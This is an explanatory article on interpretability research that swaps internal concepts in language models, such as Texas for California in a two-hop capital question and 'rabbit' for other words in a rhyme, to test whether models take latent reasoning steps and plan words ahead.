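# Swapping intermediate concepts inside language models: evidence for latent reasoning steps and planned words

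## Intermediate steps, planned words and the shortcuts that could imitate them

Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a large language model can continue with "Austin". A person who had not memorized the answer would take two steps to reach it: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Similarly, after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a model may write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a human poet would probably have thought of the word "rabbit" before writing the rest of the line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used both examples to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and later research has often revisited them.

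In both cases, the model may take a latent step, meaning that it computes an intermediate result internally, without writing it, and uses that result to reach its output. Alternatively, it may take a shortcut from the prompt to the output that does not pass through the intermediate concept. The output looks the same either way, so researchers have tried to distinguish the two by changing the model's internal representations. For example, they replace its representation of Texas with one of California and check whether its answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento". How much such a swap proves depends on which shortcuts would give the same result.

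### Inside one forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, line breaks) and produces one new token at a time. Each new token requires one forward pass, a single run through a stack of layers from bottom to top. Attention layers move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, process it within each position.

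A model has a fixed number of layers, which the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) lists among the limits on reasoning that a model does not write down. A model that writes out its working can spread a calculation over many forward passes, but one that must immediately name the capital of Dallas's state has to work out both the state and its capital in one pass. In the couplet, by contrast, each word of the second line gets its own forward pass. Attention lets each later pass read what the model computed at earlier positions, so a word represented at the line break could influence the end of the line several words later.

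At every token position the model maintains a vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of newer Claude models, reports that at the first layer this vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring token is the most likely next token. Because each layer adds to the stream, separate parts of the model can contribute support for the same answer.

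Many recognisable concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Such a direction, or a learned unit that responds to one concept, is called a feature. If *t* and *c* are directions of length one for Texas and California, and the vector *h* contains an amount *a* of *t*, the simplest swap replaces *h* with *h* − *at* + *ac*. Methods differ mainly in how they find the two directions and how large a change they make.

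Finding a concept in a model's activations is much easier than showing that the model uses it. Researchers often look for concepts with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from the activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a successful probe may be weak evidence of planning. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task needs no planning.

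The gap also occurs in practice. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three families of open models as they completed couplets. In the largest model of each family, the probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those recorded on another prompt. Patching the line break redirected the rhyme only in Google's Gemma-3-27B. The other models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and the rhyme information at the line break had almost no effect on their output.

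### Bridge entities and planned words

The Dallas question is a two-hop question because answering it requires two facts in sequence. Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated link between them. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) write this structure as a function inside a function. For "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", the inner function takes the song to Stevie Wonder and the outer one takes Stevie Wonder to his mother, Lula. A model that works this way needs the inner function's output before it can apply the outer one.

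In verse, the intermediate concept is a planned word, which the model represents before writing the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into two causal conditions. In forward planning, an early representation causes a particular later word to appear. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later one.

Their example of the first without the second is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it has read only as far as "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing. That would be forward planning. But the word "is" would very probably come next whatever the capital was, so the Austin representation has no part in producing it. In "Someone who handles financial records is", by contrast, the model has to choose between "a" and "an"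 before it writes "accountant", so the right article depends on a noun that has not appeared yet. In the couplet, "like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit" and would make no sense before "habit", the other obvious rhyme.

Other papers define planning slightly differently. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as forming an early representation that encodes something about the later word, and backward planning as using that representation to write the words in between. It calls planning "successful" only if the representation has a causal effect on the later word and the words in between make that word more likely. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) has a stricter definition, under which suppressing the representation must change the very next token, change at least one token on the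 way to the planned word, and remove that word from the output. The Austin example would not count as planning under that definition. Some disagreement over whether a given model "plans" is therefore about the definition. Hanna and Ameisen's definition suits swaps best, because each half of it predicts what will happen when someone changes the representation.

### Four routes from Dallas to Austin

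The model may have memorised how the sentence ends because the training data contained it or one very like it, a possibility Lindsey and colleagues raise themselves. Such a model may still represent Texas, since the text is about a Texan city, but its answer doesn't depend on that representation. Swapping in California should then leave "Austin" in place, unless the intervention is so strong that it garbles the output.

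A direct link between subject and answer is harder to dismiss, because Dallas and Austin often appear together in text and a model could learn to associate them without learning anything about states. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) calls this a subject–object shortcut. One example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to work out the year, 1984, first, but "United States" appears so often near her name that it could skip that step. The paper also describes a relation–object shortcut, in which a phrase such as "the country of" makes a common answer more likely whoever the question is about.

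Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, estimated how often such links are possible. They took 3,000 questions of two to four hops and counted how often the starting subject and the final answer appeared in the same Wikipedia paragraph. More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together 35,435 times, which might be enough for a model to answer a question about the nationality of Twitter's chief executive without identifying the executive. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) cites the same possibility as a reason for caution about apparent progress in factual reasoning.

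Ju and colleagues also worked out how a direct link would affect a model's answer when the intermediate fact changes. Suppose a model has learned that Japan will host the next Olympic Games, and an editor alters its weights so that the host is France. When asked for the continent, a model that reasons through the country should change its answer from Asia to Europe, while one with a direct link from the Olympics to Asia will still answer "Asia". Ju and colleagues attributed about 20% of the failures in their editing experiments to shortcuts of this kind. A swap alters activations during a single run and leaves the weights alone, but the same prediction applies. If the model links Dallas directly to Austin, replacing Texas will not change its answer.

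Parallel association predicts instead that separate cues, such as "Texas-related" and "a capital", each add support to the answer, in no particular order. The best evidence that models ever work this way comes from simpler, one-hop facts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined how Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some of its attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, attend to the subject and promote things connected with it, including Rome and Italy. Others attend to the relation and promote countries in general. The model answers "Italy" because both groups of heads promote it.

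The subject heads promote facts about the subject even when they are irrelevant to the question. When the model is asked which country Michael Jordan is from, these heads still push it toward "basketball". A system designed to reason step by step would not work this way, but the combined contributions to the model's output usually produce the right answer.

Under the remaining explanation, the model follows the same steps as the person. It computes Texas from Dallas, and a later part of the network uses Texas to look up the capital. Lindsey and colleagues reason that if the answer depends on the Texas step, replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital.

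The same dispute arises over the couplet, where the alternative to planning is improvisation, in which the model writes the line one word at a time and chooses a rhyme only at the end. Nainani and colleagues found what looks like improvisation in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the carrot line, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." One group of features tracked the sound of the rhyme and another tracked compulsion, as in "had to grab", and the features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last position. This is also parallel association, with sound and theme in place of state and capital. A swap at the line break should not change what an improvising model writes, because the model has not chosen a word by then.

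These accounts can all be partly true of one model, or even of one answer. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues expect a prediction to draw on several routes at once, from shallow matching of words that occur together to multi-hop reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that in the Dallas case, genuine two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut. So a swap that works only sometimes, or only when the intervention is strong, does not show that the latent step is missing, because a second route may still be supporting the old answer.

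### A sum that passes the swap test

Memorisation and the direct link both predict that the swap will fail, so a successful swap is evidence against them, at least as complete explanations. It is much weaker evidence against parallel association, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a model only adds up points. Texas cues from the word "Dallas" give 2 points each to Austin and Houston. Capital cues from the word "capital" give 2 points each to Austin and Sacramento. A researcher then replaces the Texas cues with California cues, which give 2 points to Sacramento.

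| Source of points | Austin | Houston | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas cues | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capital cues | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total before the swap** | **4** | **2** | **2** |
| California cues | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Capital cues | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total after the swap** | **2** | **0** | **4** |

Austin has the highest score before the swap and Sacramento has the highest after it, each with 4 points. The model passes the test even though it has no ordered steps and never looks up a capital.

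The swap still shows that this model's Texas cues affect its answer. But the model has no second stage that takes Texas as an input. Its Texas cues add 2 points each to Austin and Houston whether the question is about capitals, rivers or football teams. In a model that reasons in steps, the effect of Texas would depend on the question.

Trained networks can behave much like this toy. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) taught small models invented facts of the form *a* leads to *b* and *b* leads to *c*, then asked them to get from *a* to *c*, which they had never seen done. Their simplest model has one layer. Each input token gives every possible answer a score, and the model adds the scores, so it cannot compute *b* first and then use it. It still answered the unseen questions, as long as training also included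 the trivial task of repeating *b* when given *b*. The token for the second relation, from *b* to *c*, raised the scores of all the final answers, and the token for *a* gave the right *c* a higher score than the others.

That preference is a direct link, and it formed even though *a* and *c* never appeared together in training. Lin and colleagues attribute it to a bias in gradient descent, the standard training procedure, toward solutions that share structure between tasks. Each *a* comes to resemble its *b*, which already points to *c*. So a model can have a direct link even when the count of shared paragraphs, which Ju and colleagues measured, is low.

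Adding scores has limits, though. Accuracy fell when Lin and colleagues gave each subject more relations, and so more possible final answers. This is expected, because a sum cannot easily express that a subject goes with an answer only under one particular relation. The accuracy of a standard multi-layer GPT-2 network fell in step with the one-layer model's, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the larger network was using the same shortcut. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from small networks and synthetic facts.

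Further tests are needed to tell a latent step from a well-placed sum. Researchers have looked at whether changing the bridge entity takes effect at an earlier layer than changing the answer, whether the same swap can be reused under different questions, and how swapping a planned word affects the words between its first representation and its appearance. Evidence about layer order needs careful interpretation when it comes only from decoding activations. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) decoded the activations of two open models and found that in questions of three or four hops, the final answer could become readable at an earlier layer than the bridge entities it supposedly depends on. They did not see this in two-hop questions.

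## Case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku: changing the state and changing the rhyme

The Dallas and carrot experiments come from a single Anthropic project, described in two papers published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mostly on a small 18-layer model. In the second paper, Lindsey and colleagues apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the work came before any swap, because the researchers first had to find what represents Texas inside the model, and they wanted a method that would also reveal steps they hadn't thought of.

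### A more readable copy of the feed-forward layers

The neurons in a model's feed-forward layers are hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda tried to get around this with transcoders. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the output of a feed-forward layer using many more units, only a few of which are active at once. These units, called features, tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues extended this method to a cross-layer transcoder, which reproduces the outputs of all the feed-forward layers together. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one.

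If *x*ₗ is the residual stream at layer *l*, the features at that layer have the activations

*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ*x*ₗ),

where *E*ₗ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU keeps any number above a threshold and turns the rest into zero. The copy of the layer's output is a sum over the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

*ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁ₗ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₗ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₗₗ*a*ₗ.

Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* to bring *ŷ* close to the model's real output, with a penalty for active features. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

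Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For the small 18-layer model, the replacement picked the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. That is too unreliable for studying a single answer, so *Circuit Tracing* adds a "local" version for each prompt, which uses the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt and adds a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. Its output on that prompt then matches the original's exactly. The corrections force this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

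With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of these influences. An attribution graph maps the influences from the words of the prompt, through the active features, to the possible next tokens. The corrections appear as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Even after an algorithm removes the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

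The researchers interpret a graph by reading the texts that activate each feature and grouping related features by hand. Their Texas group contains several features that respond to different Texan contexts, including one for law and government in the state. Their "say Austin" group includes a feature that is active on landmarks in central Texas. They put it there because its main effect on this prompt is to promote the token "Austin".

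As that example shows, the boundary between "Texas" and "say Austin" is a matter of judgment. Where it is drawn is important to the swap because, if the California group contained features for saying "Sacramento", injecting it would produce "Sacramento" without a second reasoning step. Lindsey and colleagues kept features specific to Dallas or Austin out of the Texas group, and they settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. These precautions make a trivial result less likely, but a feature labelled "California" might still promote "Sacramento" a little.

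The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues call them "undoubtedly a biased sample". But they tried to choose each case before running the interventions on it, so the selection probably favours prompts with readable graphs more than prompts on which swaps work.

### What an intervention can confirm

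A graph describes the replacement model, which may produce the right output by a different route from the original model, a problem Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic unfaithfulness. One example is the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which should end in "Denmark". When they gave each layer its own transcoder, the graph had a long chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over many layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the Copenhagen features into a few at the first layer, and the graph no longer showed this reinforcement.

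This merging could be a serious problem for a study of latent steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the method on a toy model whose true circuits are known. In that model, cross-layer transcoders could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations, and the usual penalty for active features encouraged this. The paper also has preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. If the same thing happened in Haiku, its graphs would show too many shortcuts and too few latent steps. Lindsey and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, since a graph may show an indirect effect that does not exist in the model. So the graph alone is not good evidence for the Texas step or for a shortcut around it.

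The researchers therefore test each graph by intervening in the original model, using a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. They choose a group of features and a multiple, such as −2, by which to change its activation.
2. They calculate what the feed-forward outputs would be with that change, up to a chosen "intervention layer".
3. They hold the outputs of those layers at the calculated values.
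4. They run the rest of the model normally from there, except that attention patterns stay as they were in the unmodified run.

Adding the feature's direction at every layer while the model runs could count the same effect twice, although it would be simpler. A change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change that the researchers would then add again at layer 3.

Holding the outputs fixed makes some results certain in advance. Suppose a graph has feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting some token. If the researchers suppress A, B will fall almost automatically, because the intervention repeats the arithmetic that produced the graph. When B lies before the intervention layer, agreement with the graph is guaranteed. The experiment therefore tests the graph mainly by whether C and the token change too. In the Dallas case, suppressing Dallas features predictably weakens Texas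 features, and the change in the model's answer is much more informative. Lindsey and colleagues also treat effects on the output as their most important evidence.

Even in these experiments, the researchers have some freedom in how they intervene. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several intervention layers and use the one with the largest effect, and they describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc. Setting a group of features to zero often changes the output too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They also often inject new features at well above their typical activation. They suspect that such strong interventions are necessary because each one captures only part of the mechanism. A parallel route that still supports the old answer could also make them necessary.

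In a broader check on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The graph's predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers after it. This accuracy is probably enough to support claims about large groups of features, but claims about a detailed chain of steps need more direct evidence.

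### Suppressing parts of the Dallas circuit

After "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate the Texas group, with some contribution from features for the word "state". Separately, features for "capital" activate a group that the researchers label "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both promote the token "Austin", partly directly and partly through the "say Austin" group. Dallas also connects to "say Austin" without going through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues believe this shortcut coexists with the two-step route.

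The direct support from Texas and "say a capital" looks very much like parallel association. The "say Austin" group is a better candidate for a real second step, because its features have thresholds. For example, a feature might become active only when its inputs total more than 3 points, with Texas and "say a capital" each contributing 2. It would be active only when both were present, so the effect of Texas would depend on whether the question asked for a capital. The graph shows that both groups feed into "say Austin", but it is harder to tell how closely the real features resemble this example.

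The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time, setting it to −2 times its original activation. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model predicted other state capitals, with "Albany" at 34% and "Sacramento" at 33%. Suppressing "say a capital" made "Texas" the most likely next word, at 76%, with "Houston" at 3%. Suppressing "state" made little difference, and "Austin" stayed at 91%.

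These results fit the two-step account, but a model that only adds up cues would behave similarly. It would name some other capital if its cues for the place were suppressed, and something else Texan if its cues for capitals were. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a question that needs only one fact. When their small model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", suppressing either the features for Jordan or those for "sport" greatly weakened "basketball" but changed the other group much less. The two groups work in parallel there, and the question has no bridge entity.

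Suppressing Texas is more useful for judging the shortcut. It cut "Austin" to 6%, and no other token rose above 11%, even though the Dallas features were as active as before. The direct connection from Dallas to "say Austin" was evidently too weak to produce the answer alone, but the intervention may exaggerate this. JumpReLU never gives a feature a negative activation, so a setting of −2 removes the support from Texas and also pushes against whatever Texas normally promotes, including "Austin". Setting the group to zero would be a fairer test of how well the shortcut works without Texas.

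### Replacing Texas

To get a representation of another state for the swap, the researchers traced the graph for a matching prompt about Oakland, which had a California group where the Dallas graph had a Texas group. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, and the model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. They repeated this with a group from each of four other prompts, always suppressing Texas at −2.

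| City in the source prompt | Group put in place of Texas | Injection strength | Model's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | +2 | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | +2 | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | +8 | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | +8 | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | +8 | Constantinople (93%) |

All five answers are correct for the new place, which is strong evidence that neither memorisation nor a direct link from Dallas to Austin fully explains how the model answers.

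The answer "Victoria" suggests that the injected British Columbia features combined with something in the prompt that specifies a capital. Vancouver is much better known than Victoria, and the features came from a prompt about Vancouver, so "Vancouver" would have been a natural answer if the injection had only made the model talk about British Columbia. The Byzantine Empire result is weaker evidence, because Constantinople is so closely associated with the empire that injecting the empire's features strongly might be enough to produce the name.

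The two American states needed a strength of +2, while the other places needed +8. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places other than US states may "fit" less naturally into the circuit that the Dallas prompt activates. This seems plausible, since the prompt asks about a state. The difference also suggests that the second step, if there is one, isn't a completely general operation for finding capitals. And at eight times their usual activation, the injected features are well outside the model's normal range, so these three swaps are weaker evidence about its ordinary behaviour than the California one.

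All five swaps used the same question, though, so a model that simply added Texas cues to capital cues would pass all of them. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions of the attribution-graph work by researchers at five organisations, and other groups have since found a similar Dallas circuit in open-weight models.

### Opposites and sums

Two other experiments on Haiku come closer to testing whether a feature's effect depends on the task. In both, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced some of its features with features taken from an English prompt. In the first, they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", and the answer changed to "cold" in all three languages. In the second, they kept the features for "small" but replaced those for "opposite" with features for "synonym",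 and the model gave words such as "little" or "tiny" in the language of the question.

It would be difficult to produce this result by summing separate cues. If the cue "opposite" simply added points to "large", the model would tend to give "large" as the opposite of "hot" as well. The effect of "opposite" has to depend on the word it applies to, much as the effect of "capital" in the second step of a two-hop question has to depend on whether the state is Texas or California.

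There are two reasons for caution. First, the synonym features had to be set to six times their usual activation, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as unnaturally strong, while changing the operand took only 1.5 times. Second, part of the influence of the "opposite" features seems to come from changing where the model attends. Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can't explain this part.

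The other experiment concerns an intermediate number. Haiku was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the right year was 1995. The graph suggested that the model had added the volume number to the year before the journal's founding. These numbers end in 6 and 9, and one feature responds when numbers with those endings are added. The same feature is active when the model calculates 36 + 59, and when it predicts the end time of a measurement in an astronomical table. Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with features for adding two numbers ending in 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

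It's hard to explain this by an association between *Polymer* and 1995, because the change matched what addition would produce, and the feature works in settings that share almost nothing except the sum. The graph can't explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

A third arithmetic example, the expression "(4 + 5) * 3", shows how a model might avoid giving an intermediate result as its answer. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9", but when the context shows that a multiplication remains, they also feed into features that use 9 to reach 27. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model reuses its circuits in this way, though this claim relies more on the graph than the *Polymer* result does.

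### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues expected the carrot couplet to show improvisation, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the last word. But when they traced the graph back from "rabbit", an important part of it led to the newline token between the two lines.

At the end of the first line, features on the word "it" represent its sound. They activate features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", on the newline token. These support features for saying "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The "rabbit" and "habit" features seem to be the ordinary ones for those words, with no special role in planning. Both are active on the newline token, so the model has not yet selected a single word.

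The researchers then changed the features at the newline and measured the effect in two ways. In the first test, they fixed the second line as far as "His hunger was like a starving" and looked at how the model finished it. In the second, they let the model write the whole line and estimated the probability of each final word from 500 samples.

| Change at the newline | Endings after "like a starving" | Final words when the model writes the whole line |
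|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
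| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

The most striking result in the fixed-text test is that the model chose "habit" 95% of the time after the researchers suppressed "rabbit" several words earlier, even though "a starving habit" barely makes sense. An improvising model would have picked a rhyme that suited the words just before it.

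The changes to the rhyme features suggest another step before the model chooses a word. When the researchers injected only an "ee" sound, the model produced "chimpanzee", which has that sound and also suits a starving animal. When they suppressed the original sound without adding another, the model still named animals, but ones that don't rhyme with "grab it". Sound and meaning therefore seem to contribute separately to the choice of a word, much as place and "capital" do in the Dallas question.

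The results were less clear-cut when the model wrote the whole line itself. Although the most likely line ends in "rabbit", only 22% of sampled lines did. Suppressing "rabbit" nearly eliminated that ending, but the share of lines ending in "habit" also fell, from 34% to 26%, while lines ending in "it" became more common. With both words suppressed, the model still ended 30% of its lines in "it", and the other endings were spread over many words. The model apparently has ways to finish the couplet that don't depend on either of the planned words the researchers found.

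The strengths here were also higher than in the California swap. Most suppressions were at −10, and the "green" injection was at +15 with the text fixed and +5 when the model wrote the whole line. Changes this large could disrupt the model enough to make the result meaningless, but that is unlikely here because the lines remained fluent and usually ended in a word that matched the change.

### Why the position of the change matters

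Another worry about the "green" result is that the injected features might just make the model say the word. To check this, the researchers made the same change at each token position in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green". The change raised the probability of "green" only when applied at the newline.

Later positions seem to get the planned word from the newline, which makes the newline the planning site. If the features only pushed the output toward "green", they should have worked at least as well near the end of the line, but they didn't. This is good evidence for forward planning in this couplet, though the sweep covers only one poem. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how later positions come to attend to the newline. Ma and Rui's patching result in Gemma-3-27B points to the same site, and other researchers have looked for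 rhyme planning in open-weight models with mixed results.

Backward planning also requires the planned word to affect the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues traced a second graph from "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the newline supported a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", and these promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit". Suppressing "rabbit" therefore also removed the comparison, and the new words led up to "habit", the other candidate rhyme.

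The most distinctive finding in the poem study is that the intervention changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. A bias toward one final word could explain the change in that word, but not the change from "like a starving" to "a powerful", which began three words earlier. Injecting "green" similarly changed whole lines. One of them described the carrot thief as having "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green", which has a different sentence structure from the original.

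### The test on 25 poems

To test whether this worked beyond the carrot couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" at the planning site in a random sample of 25 poems. They report that the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit".

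One of the listed successes for "rabbit" is the line "Soft and slow like a timid hare". It doesn't end in the injected word, so either the researchers counted close synonyms or they included this example by mistake. Either way, the line suggests that the injected features represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word itself.

In these examples the injected word doesn't rhyme with the first line, so the intervention overrode the main constraint on the model's usual choice. The lines varied in quality. "Upon the meadow's verdant green" leads naturally to its last word, but a poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green", where "green" looks like an afterthought. The 70% figure counts only final words, so it measures forward planning but not how often the model rewrote the rest of the line to fit.

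Injecting a planned word also doesn't show how often the model plans without help. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked features for the right words, or the model may not have planned those lines. An injection can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it supplies a planned word whether or not the model already had one.

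## Swapping unspoken intermediates across many prompts in Claude 4.5 models

The five Dallas swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku all used one question, and each needed a group of features that the researchers had picked by hand. In July 2026, another Anthropic team published a method that gives a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary without hand-labelling, so they could try the same kind of swap on dozens of questions. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argues that many parts of a Claude model share one small store of concepts, by analogy with a theory of conscious access in the brain. The experiments on unspoken intermediates don't depend on that analogy. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues ran most of these experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

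### A direction for every word

The method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Adding a small vector *δ* to the residual stream *h* at layer *l* and position *p* changes the final-layer vector at position *q* by approximately *Jδ*, where *q* is either *p* or a later position. *J* is the Jacobian matrix. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*th number of the final vector changes with the *j*th number of *h*. Multiplying *Jδ* by the model's output matrix *W* gives the approximate change in every token's score, *WJδ*.

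A Jacobian taken from a single prompt reflects whatever that prompt uses a concept for. If the prompt asks how many legs a spider has, a push toward "spider" may mostly raise the score of "8". In unrelated text, the same push should mostly make the model more likely to say "spider". To keep the general effect and lose the local one, the researchers average over many contexts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *q*) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, position *p*), with *q* ≥ *p*.

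The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. Each row of *WJ*ₗ is one token's J-lens vector at layer *l*. On average over the passages, a small push along the vector for "spider" raises the score of "spider", now or later in the text, faster than an equal push in any other direction.

The J-lens can also read activations. Multiplying *h* by *J*ₗ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, applies the output step without *J*ₗ and works well only in late layers. The tuned lens, also older, trains a map at each layer to predict the model's final output, and it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a two-hop question about Mars whose answer is "red", the tuned lens gives "red" from about 38% of the way through the network, while the J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then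 "red". In all three Claude models, swaps along J-lens vectors also changed answers substantially more often than swaps along the vectors of either older lens.

The J-lens produces lists that are mostly noise in the first third of the network. It also has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept with no one-token name may show up as several fragments or not at all.

### Exchanging two coordinates

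To replace one concept with another, the researchers first measure how much of each the activation contains. They put two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix *V* = [*v*ₛ *v*ₜ], where *s* is the concept to remove and *t* the one to insert, and compute

*c* = *V*†*h*.

Here *V*† is the pseudoinverse of *V*. It gives the two amounts, *c*ₛ and *c*ₜ, that bring *c*ₛ*v*ₛ + *c*ₜ*v*ₜ as close as possible to *h*. The swap exchanges these amounts, an operation with the symbol *σ*, and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

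new *h* = *h* + *V*(*σ*(*c*) − *c*).

For example, let *v*ₛ = (1, 0, 0), *v*ₜ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *h* = (2.3, 0.4, 3).

1. The first two numbers of *h* equal 2 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8), so *c* = (2, 0.5).
2. Exchanging the amounts gives (0.5, 2).
3. The first two numbers become 0.5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 1.6).
4. Neither vector has anything in the third place, so the 3 stays and the new activation is (1.7, 1.6, 3).

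The pseudoinverse is necessary because the source and target vectors overlap. The true amount of the target in the activation *h* is 0.5, but a plain dot product of *h* with *v*ₜ gives 1.7. Most of that 1.7 comes from the source concept, whose vector points partly in the same direction.

In the Haiku experiments, the researchers had to choose strengths such as −2 and +8. Here the activation sets the strength, because the target receives the amount the source had. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes double the change. In the example, doubling turns the amounts into −1 and 3.5, so the activation has a negative amount of the source concept. Success at double strength is therefore weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

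### From single examples to fifty questions

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the answer changed to "6". As with the answer "Victoria" in the Dallas swaps, the model had to combine the replacement with what the question asked for.

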